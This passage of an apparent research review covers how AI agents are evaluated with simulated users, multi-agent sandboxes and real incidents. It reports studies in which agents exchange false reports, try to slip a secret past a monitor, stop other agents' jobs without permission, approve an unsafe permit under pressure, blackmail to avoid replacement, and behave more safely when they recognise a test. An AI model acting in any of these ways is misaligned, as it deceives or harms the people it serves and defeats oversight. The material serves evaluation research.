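The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than these examples suggest. Zhou and colleagues counted emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Simulated users often react too obligingly, unlike simulated drivers, which sometimes fail to react at all when the car leaves its recorded path.

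### Asking the simulator to be difficult

A possible remedy is to describe real customers to the simulator and tell it to behave like them. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a new prompt, they asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors.

The simulated user's polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. The share of its words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, compared with 32% for people. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer even though the prompt had asked for more frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

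This test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist. But a prompt written to correct one of the simulated user's habits can disturb several others, and a developer without human conversations for comparison would not notice.

### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether one simulated user can represent different groups of people. They chose 18 of the 115 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

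Before involving any people, the researchers ran all 115 tasks with four simulated users. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulator moved the result by almost nine points. A difference that large could reverse the ranking of two agents if their developers had used different simulators.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o also simulated the customer. The agent's average success rate was 50.0% with this simulator and 45.2% with American participants. The direction of the error depended on task difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with Americans.

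Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They sorted the tasks by the agent's success in five runs with the simulator and then used the same success rates in the comparison. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of producing no successes in five runs. It would then count as one of the hardest, and the agent would probably do better on it in any new set of runs, whether with people or with the simulator. Likewise, the agent probably succeeded in all five runs of some tasks partly by luck. A second set of simulated runs would have shown how much of the error was due to chance.

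The next table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The error is the gap between success rates with people and with the simulator, averaged across the six levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
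| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two American groups was too large for that, and it grew with age. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues took age, education and experience with AI into account. But all the participants in the first group were white and all those in the second were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other ways the groups may differ.

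Changing the prompt had mixed effects here too. Telling the simulator to use fewer polite phrases reduced its error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

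### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, agents did better on average with most simulated users than with people. The gap reached 14 points for the easiest simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study and was about 5 points for Americans in Seshadri and colleagues'. For speakers of Standard American English of all ages, agents succeeded about as often in simulation (50.0%) as with people (50.6%). But the average error within each difficulty level was 11.7 points for this group, because the simulator was too hard on some tasks and too easy on others, and these errors cancelled out in the overall rate.

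A developer can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points. Zhou and colleagues' outcome score doesn't show where simulation is too hard, because it doesn't distinguish positive gaps from negative ones.

Both studies found that simulated users were far more polite than real people, but their findings on message length differ more. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated users averaged 13.4 words per message, while the averages for groups of people ranged from about 11 to 15. An average can hide the near absence of very short messages that Zhou and colleagues found in simulation.

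Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to see who was responsible. They blamed the agent in 22 of the simulated and 11 of the human conversations, the customer in 18 and 28 respectively, and both in one and five. Failures that both sides cause are the closest thing in either study to a harmful interaction. Simulation may be missing most of them, but six cases are too few to be sure.

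Participants may have made some of the customers' mistakes only because they were role-playing. Real customers know which lamp they want, while a participant works from written instructions and can misread them. Agents might then do worse with participants than with real customers, which would make simulated users look too easy. But a participant also has no money at stake and little reason to keep arguing about a refund.

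Role-playing also limits what people can do. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to invent information, so none of them could properly play a customer who lies. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had not followed instructions well enough. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had found acceptable. This filtering could remove some of the unusual behaviour that matters most for rare interactions.

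### Simulators that break their own rules

A simulated user can also spoil a test by not following its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulated users for this on 375 tasks from newer versions of tau-bench, which add phone support and banking. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the simulator's instructions and judged each conversation against them.

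In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one rule. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one customer opened with a name and phone number. This happened 480 times and hardly affected the agent's success rate. But when the agent succeeded in these conversations, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked slightly fewer questions, so it got full credit for an easier task. The simulated user departed from the customer's goal less often, in 134 cases, but this lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points.

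Other simulated users invented facts. One said it was turning off aeroplane mode, but it never used the tool to do so, and the phone stayed in that mode. Another said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed.

A developer can't detect these faults from the agent's results. The agent's success rate on phone support was 94.7% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its rules as the customer in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. Claude's judgements also missed some errors. Of the 54 phone-support conversations in which the customer failed to take a required action, 23 still passed every criterion.

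Jain and Sandhu measure how well simulated users follow instructions, not how realistic they are. Real customers also give their names before being asked, and some say they have restarted a router when they haven't. A simulator with a perfect score would never do either. But when a model loses track of its tools and the simulated user falsely claims to have changed a setting as a result, the frequency of that claim isn't evidence of how often real customers make it.

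### Models trained to act as users

General-purpose language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may be why they are so helpful when they simulate customers. Several teams have instead trained simulators on what real users write. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants do substantially worse with these simulators and show weaknesses that don't appear with cooperative ones.

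However, a simulator that lowers the agent's score is not necessarily realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. The models' indexes were also low, from 46.9 to 67.2, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these models made the tasks harder because they were bad at following complicated instructions.

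Two of the four, UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion, did much better at imitating ordinary chatbot users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These users had their own reasons for asking, so nobody was role-playing. The method has four steps:

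1. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond and give background.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
3. A clustering program sorts the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups.
4. The researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each group.

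This comes close to measuring coverage if each group is treated as a scenario class. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Between two sets of real users, it was 0.028 on programming tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. Between the best simulators and real users, it was 0.246 and 0.411. HumanLM-opinion, which came last in Zhou and colleagues' study, was within 0.001 of the best on programming. UserLM-8B was the best on writing, but its developers had trained it on WildChat.

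On programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users lacked some real behaviour, such as terse messages and blunt orders, and added greetings, farewells and gratitude that real users seldom express. Most of the simulators resembled each other, so running several adds less variety than would be expected from their number. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on programming only from 0.246 to 0.226.

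Models trained on one company's records can simulate customers well enough to fool people. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 87,677 technical-support chats between real customers and human staff. Sixteen volunteers could hardly tell the best model's conversations from real ones, but a classifier did so with 97.7% accuracy. The model had written both sides of the conversation, so the simulated staff may have given some of them away. The classifier was less accurate on single customer messages in real conversations, scoring 77.9% for the same model.

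Each conversation can therefore look plausible even when the collection as a whole is unrealistic. Similarly, *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators that sounded human to a language model could still use a less human range of words.

Training also seems to improve simulated ratings. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators rated 909 real conversations, and the trained ones agreed better with the participants' own ratings than the ones that had only a prompt. But imitating particular users remains difficult. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 was not much better at it than Qwen3-8B, a much less capable model.

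### Faults that realism scores miss

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested whether existing measures give a simulated user a lower score when it is damaged. The researchers damaged a simulated user in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, giving it a different goal, or making it favour one agent. Three sets of measures detected five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none.

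The team's own measures detected all ten, but the researchers designed them after seeing what the other measures missed. The tasks also involved building things such as apps and games, whereas the index came from customer service. Even so, a simulator could score well on the index and still approve work that no real user would accept.

The researchers then compared six undamaged simulators with 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on their own projects. In one test, they checked whether the simulated users' reactions ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The best simulator ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way as real users, and a simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched on about 26. Random guessing would match on 18 on average. MIMESIS-9B, the only trained user model among the six, scored lowest on this test.

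One conversation shows how a ranking based on simulated users can be wrong. The user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Simulating uncooperative users

If simulated users are too cooperative, developers can program them to be difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates four kinds of difficult behaviour, chosen from marketing research and real chatbot logs: asking for services that don't exist, wandering off topic, losing patience, and sending incomplete messages. A separate module controls each. An impatient user, for example, becomes more likely to get angry each time the agent fails or causes a delay, and stays cynical after the first outburst. This behaviour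 is interactive because it depends on what the agent has done.

Users who went off topic lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users across five agents and two benchmarks. On tau-bench, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 45.5% of tasks with cooperative users, 45.1% with impatient users, 39.5% with users who went off topic and 33.8% with users who were impatient and also went off topic. The two behaviors together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, although chance could explain the extra loss. These agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better.

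Shim and colleagues checked realism by asking nine people to compare their simulator with one that had only been told to be difficult. The annotators preferred the new simulator about 70% of the time. Nobody compared it with real uncooperative customers, so the study shows that such users could cause failures, but not how often they would. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the user had not supplied all the necessary information, so even their impatient customers never leave halfway through.

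### Typical behaviour and rare behaviour

These comparisons concern typical behaviour. They show that simulated users vary too little, so simulated users probably also miss much of what people do rarely, but none of the comparisons measures this directly. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 had only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in Zhou and colleagues' 495 human conversations, and one that occurs in one in 10,000 had a 5% chance.

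Like the realism score for simulated drivers, these scores would hardly change if a simulator left out a rare group of users. If one real user in 1,000 belongs to a group that the simulator never produces, the omission adds at most 0.0005 to the divergence in Mehri and colleagues' method. The best simulator's total divergence is hundreds of times larger than that.

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) comes closest to testing rarity. The researchers took the least common 20% of customer requests in real conversations, such as questions about obscure fees, and had simulators write messages about them. As judged by a language model, a customer-service agent did worse on the messages from a trained simulator than on those from general-purpose models. But an obscure fee is a rare topic, which a developer can simply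 add to the simulated customer's instructions. The test does not show whether the simulator would produce a rare sequence of replies.

A direct test would need far more human conversations, and some companies have them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues drew on 442,516 real sessions when they chose which faults to plant. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 44 times in that many. Researchers could cut off each of these conversations just before the unusual step, let a simulated user continue it many times, and count how often the same step occurs. They would also need to do the same with ordinary conversations that begin similarly, to check that the simulator doesn't produce the step too often.

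Even then, as with recorded traffic, the results would apply only to the agents in the logs. The first evidence of how real customers surprise a new agent would come from records of them dealing with it, such as those from a shop run by an AI.

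## Sandbox experiments with groups of language-model agents

Tests with a simulated customer usually involve only two parties. A multi-agent sandbox is an artificial environment in which several language-model agents trade, share work or compete without real consequences. Researchers have produced many harmful interactions in sandboxes, but mostly by creating the conditions for them. None of the experiments shows how often such interactions would occur in real use.

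### How a sandbox works

A designer has to specify each agent's role and goal, who can send messages to whom, what the agents share, and a rule for deciding whether they have caused harm. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built 15 such scenarios. In one, five agents provide image, text, video, code and voice services from a single server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server cuts everyone's share:

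units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one of them raises its request to 8, it receives about 5.6 and the others receive 2.8. If all five request 8, each receives only 2. An agent gets more by asking for more whatever the others do, so agents that care only about their own share will overload the server. The harm rule is simple because a program can calculate how much computing power the group has lost.

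The researchers tried three prompts, which told the agents to put their own work first, to put avoiding an overload first, or to pursue both goals without a stated priority. The last two reduced the losses, but none eliminated them.

In other sandboxes it is harder to tell whether the interaction caused the harm. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led framework for testing groups of agents in companies, gives the example of several service agents that can each compensate a customer. Each payment may be within the agent's limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. *EAIR* counts this as an interaction failure only if the records show where the agents' work met, how that contributed to the problem, that it broke a company rule, and which steps prove it.

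### Fifteen scenarios

Huang and colleagues ran most conditions three to ten times, changing one factor at a time, such as a fee or a sentence in a prompt.

| Scenario | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Three sellers set prices for ten rounds and can exchange messages | Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with basic prompts, 0 of 5 with advice to think long-term, and 3 of 5 with a patient persona added |
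| Monopolised resource | Three agents queue for cheap computing time and can move each other forward | The first agent promoted the third in 4 of 6 runs and never promoted the second |
| Avoided work | Three agents divide up a project with unequal rewards | All 3 runs failed when two of the three steps paid badly |
| False reports | One agent relays map information to another | 72 of 128 reports were false, with some in each of 8 runs |
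| Bargaining advantage | A supplier knows the most a buyer can pay | The supplier took up to 68% of the possible gain |
| Majority pressure | Seven agents relying on popular sources outnumber three careful checkers | The final verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs |
| Deference to authority | A senior doctor recommends the wrong treatment | The group followed it in 0 of 10 runs without a cue about the doctor's experience and 10 of 10 with one |
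| Deadlock | Three agents with conflicting customs plan a festival | 1 of 3 runs reached the agreement threshold without a mediator, and 3 of 3 with one |
| Outdated orders | News contradicts a share-trading instruction | Only 1 of 12 runs changed course early |
| Missing questions | Agents pass on an ambiguous request | No agent asked for clarification, although the same model did so when used alone |
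| Duplicated work | One agent divides a report among three others | Some work overlapped in all 18 runs |
| Abandoned role | A packer loses points while waiting for a slower picker | Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the picker's job in 9 of 10 runs, GPT-4o mini in none |
| Overloaded server | Five agents request computing power | No prompt prevented overloads |
| Hidden messages | One agent tries to get a secret number past a monitor | 0 of 10 runs succeeded |
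| Distorted messages | Three agents turn a product report into an advertisement | Average distortion was 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10 |

Deference to authority had the strongest effect. In both conditions, one agent recommended the correct treatment, and then the doctor, whose prompt gave it strong biases, recommended the wrong one. The conditions differed only in the last two agents' prompts, which in the deference condition described the doctor as highly experienced but also warned that authorities can be wrong. All ten runs in that condition failed, which puts the true failure rate above 74% with 95% confidence. Because the researchers planted the doctor's mistake and used the same clinical case every time, the experiment shows that an error can spread this way but doesn't measure how often one would arise.

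Many of the other differences could be due to chance. For example, if the patient persona had no effect on the sellers, there would still be about a one in 12 chance that all three colluding runs would fall in the group with the persona rather than the one with only long-term advice. The failure to send hidden messages is also weak evidence about current systems, because the only model tested was GPT-4o mini.

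Some of these failures come from behavior that can also help. In a second test of majority pressure, a moderator had to choose how to fix a faulty phone. It changed its answer in all four runs where it started out correct and the majority was wrong, and in three of the four where it started out wrong and the majority was correct.

### Markets and teams

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open-ended sandbox built at Microsoft. Some agents represent customers and others represent invented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The agents can search, send and check for messages, make offers and pay. A customer's agent doesn't know in advance which restaurants have the right dishes or what they charge, and a restaurant's agent doesn't know the customer's budget.

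The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Agents that share a goal can also do worse as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

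The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and ran each version about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main explanation appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Single agents led teams by 24 points across all the models, but by only 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair. The model that labelled these behaviours had access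 to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and allow it to change any part.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of its members, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

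Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person. They wrote 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for something shared, and compared a group of agents that could message each other with a single coordinator serving everyone. The table shows results for two of the five models.

| What people share | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: group | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: group |
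|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Value of changes included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the group did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's working context before it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 groups succeeded in 73% of episodes they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the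 researchers reran those episodes without the block.

Larger groups also became passive. As the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Direct messaging between agents didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 groups successfully booked 81% of patients without it and 70% with it.

### Eliciting, discovering and estimating failures

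A sandbox can do three very different things. It can produce a failure that its designer planned for, reveal one that nobody specified, or help estimate how often a failure would happen in use.

Most results so far are of the first kind. Huang and colleagues defined each failure before the runs, and the server's allocation rule rewarded agents for overloading it. Srinivasan and colleagues chose their two programming tasks because earlier research had found a gap between teams and single agents. Such experiments are useful for finding causes and testing remedies, but they can't show that a sandbox will uncover dangers its designers have not imagined.

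Paliskara and colleagues planned the competition for resources in their scenarios, then read the transcripts and found failures they had not written in. In some clinic runs without messaging, agents based on GPT-5.6-terra gave five empty replies in a row, and the software then retired them. Later calls to those agents went unanswered, including callbacks from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. The retirement rule was part of the sandbox and may not exist in a real clinic, but the example shows how a rule that looks harmless can combine with an agent's behaviour to cause failures.

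The preference for first offers in *Magentic Marketplace* is another partial example, because the researchers were looking for biases in general but didn't script this one. Ma and colleagues use an AI auditor that can report violations beyond the one each sandbox was built to test. The auditor can only report what it recognises as a violation, so it could miss a new kind of harm that looks like ordinary business.

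None of these studies estimates how often a failure would happen in use. That would require

failure rate in use = Σ (share of encounters in class i × failure rate in class i)

where the sum runs over all scenario classes. A sandbox can estimate the second factor if its agents are realistic. The first has to come from real use, and these researchers chose their scenarios for other reasons. Their samples are also too small for rare failures.

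### Generating scenarios automatically

One way to get more variety is to have a language model write the scenarios. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, did this for 16 categories of unsafe behaviour, such as exceeding one's authority or drifting away from the original task:

1. For each category, the researchers described how the failure works, which limits the agent must respect, and what safe and unsafe behaviour look like.
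2. Human experts wrote seven complete scenarios as examples.
3. GPT-5.4 used the description and the examples to write 100 more.
4. Another model scored these for quality, and the selection process kept 60 that covered the main causes of failure without too much repetition. People checked a sample.

This gave 67 scenarios per category and 1,072 in total. In each test, GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who pressures the agent and adapts to its actions, while software simulates the agent's tools. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but the original records show a fire-safety check is still outstanding. The attacker mentions the approaching deadline, asks the agent not to repeat the review, and finally tells it to update the permit. The agent checks the records, finds the problem and approves the building anyway.

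The researchers ran 12 agents through every scenario twice, once with a prompt expressing trust in the agent to work independently and once with a safety warning. Across the 25,728 tests, the agents behaved unsafely 47.1% of the time on average, and several did so more than 70% of the time.

The figure of almost half doesn't measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely, because every category has the same number of scenarios, however common it is in practice, and every scenario includes an attacker. The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, since all 60 generated scenarios in a category come from one description and seven examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, built the tools, played the attacker and served as the main judge, so a kind of situation that it tends to overlook could be missing at every stage.

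The categories also describe what a single agent does wrong. In the compensation example, every service agent stays within its own limit, so a judge examining the agents one at a time would find nothing unsafe. The company loses money only because the payments add up. Adding more scenarios to the 16 categories would not reveal this loss, because each judgment would still cover only one agent.

Other test collections have similar gaps. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 collections and found that they often listed many risk categories without testing each one thoroughly. They also ran 12 models through four collections. The rankings had a concordance of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), so a model that looks safe on one collection may look unsafe on another.

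### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, described earlier with the limits of fixed test sets, comes closest to estimating frequencies. The researchers convert p, the estimated probability that a query will draw a particular harmful output, to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. According to extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often follows a nearly straight line for the highest scores. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of queries.

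Suppose that among 900 queries, the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the harmful output and the tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million chance. Extending a line through just these two points gives a chance of about one in 60 for the most dangerous of 90,000 queries. The developer can therefore predict that a harmful output will probably appear after release, even if none appeared in the sample.

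To extend this to several parties, a tester would start with situations instead of queries, and p would be the probability that the whole exchange in a given situation ends in harm. This probability is much harder to estimate. If the harm is one particular text, the tester can compute its chance directly from the model's word probabilities, but a harmful deal between two agents can come about through an enormous number of different conversations. The tester would have to run each situation many times, and 100 runs would be too few to distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

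The runs would also take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues ran each of 74 scenarios once with a group of Opus 5 agents, using a total of about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that rate, running each of 900 situations 100 times would take about 4 trillion tokens. A tester could reduce the number of runs by starting some midway, when trouble is already developing, but would need to know how often exchanges reach that point and whether what happened earlier affects the outcome.

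The forecast would be reliable only if the starting situations were a fair sample of real encounters and the simulated counterparts responded as real ones do. It could also fail if the worst harm has a different cause from the most dangerous cases in the sample. For example, if two agents form a coalition only when a particular fee is zero, which happens in one situation in 50,000, the ten most dangerous of 900 sampled situations will probably contain no information about it. The estimate would also become outdated when either party changed its software, and a company may not know when another company has updated its agent.

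### Groups built from one model

Many sandboxes use the same model for every agent, which can make the agents' choices too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example in which nine agents each had to choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so the group could finish eight if the agents split up. In some runs, all nine saw the same evidence that A was working and chose it, so the group completed only six jobs. If each agent had chosen A with 81% probability, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

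Using only one model can also hide conflict. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. A sandbox containing only Opus 5 agents would therefore never test how Opus 5 responds when another agent stops its job.

Similar agents are realistic in some settings, though. A company that runs a team of agents may well use one model for all of them, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, and different companies may also buy their agents from the same few suppliers. Shared habits are then part of the real risk, and a sandbox that replaced some agents with other models would hide that risk. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that a model supervising agents similar to itself may share their biases, but does not test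 it.

The right mix of agents for a test depends on where the agent will work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments where agents encounter unfamiliar agents. A group built from one model is a reasonable test for the first. For the other two, a developer needs several models and should also vary the instructions, tools and memory, because two companies can turn the same model into very different agents.

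### Agreement, short runs and missing stakes

Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, and agents in groups can also agree too readily. The experiments on majority pressure and authority provide quantitative evidence of this, but they don't compare the agents with people, who also follow majorities and experts. But the three festival planners, who had firm and conflicting customs, never reached the agreement threshold in two of their three unmediated runs. A designer can therefore get more or less agreement by changing the prompts, which makes it hard to know what level is realistic.

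Most sandbox runs are also short. Huang and colleagues used at most ten rounds in many of their scenarios, and the main tests in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* allowed four turns, including those for "Long-Horizon Instability". If a failure has a 1% chance of starting in each round, it will appear in about 4% of four-round runs but in 63% of 100-round runs. Some failures, such as a gradual loss of trust between two trading partners, can't appear in a short run at all. Jia and colleagues repeated 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns, but agents that work together for weeks may exchange thousands of messages.

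Sandbox experiments also have no real stakes, which matters mainly because agents in actual use act for people who respond to losses. A restaurant owner whose agent kept losing orders would change its instructions, and a customer who received the wrong meal might complain or leave. These reactions can stop a failure or make it worse. *Magentic Marketplace* uses invented customers and businesses, so it cannot measure how real owners would react. Measuring the effect of stakes would require running the same exchange with and without real money, and none of the experiments described here did that.

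### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models did better when the transcripts showed agents using tools, as agents do in most sandboxes.

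A model can behave much more safely when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a sandbox in which an agent could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the same features of a run may have affected both the belief and the choice. The difference is still large enough that a sandbox could seriously underestimate the danger.

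Cues in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the safety warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most areas. A scenario that looks like a safety test might also act as a warning, although Jia and colleagues did not set out to measure that.

The problem of agents recognising tests is worse in groups, because one agent can tell the others that the situation looks artificial. Each agent also has more clues, such as counterparts who all write in the same style or a marketplace where nobody asks for a refund. Developers can search transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the rest, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check, as with simulated users, would be to have the sandbox continue recorded exchanges between deployed agents and compare the results with what those agents did next.

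## Incidents in deployed systems

Deployed agents meet people who follow no script and have something at stake. When an encounter goes wrong, investigators can sometimes work out what each party did, which makes it possible to identify what a simulator would have needed to produce the same event. In several recent cases, it would have needed to include people whom traffic simulators usually leave out, such as the remote staff who advise robotaxis.

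### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped on an undivided road to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, which means that drivers in both directions must stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, gives the sequence of events:

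1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
4. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

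Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The sixth, a Waymo car, was the only one that had stopped, requested advice and received a wrong answer.

A simulator can add a school bus to a scene as easily as it can add a mattress. To produce this episode, it would also need drivers who pass the bus illegally and a remote assistant who sometimes makes mistakes, because the car will pass the test every time if the assistant is always right. The assistant has to be simulated like any other counterpart, since the answer depends on the question the car sends, when it sends it and what the assistant can see.

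The assistant's wrong answer is easy to script in a simulation because it is only one word. Estimating how often it would occur is harder, partly because the NTSB has not said why the assistant gave it. Seeing other cars pass the bus may have led the assistant to think the bus's signals were off, or the cars may have had no influence. If passing traffic does mislead assistants, then drivers' mistake of passing the bus and assistants' mistake about its signals will occur together more often than their separate rates suggest.

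### How an update caused earlier violations

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous autumn, at first for a different reason. According to NHTSA, in the case that prompted a federal investigation, a car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off.

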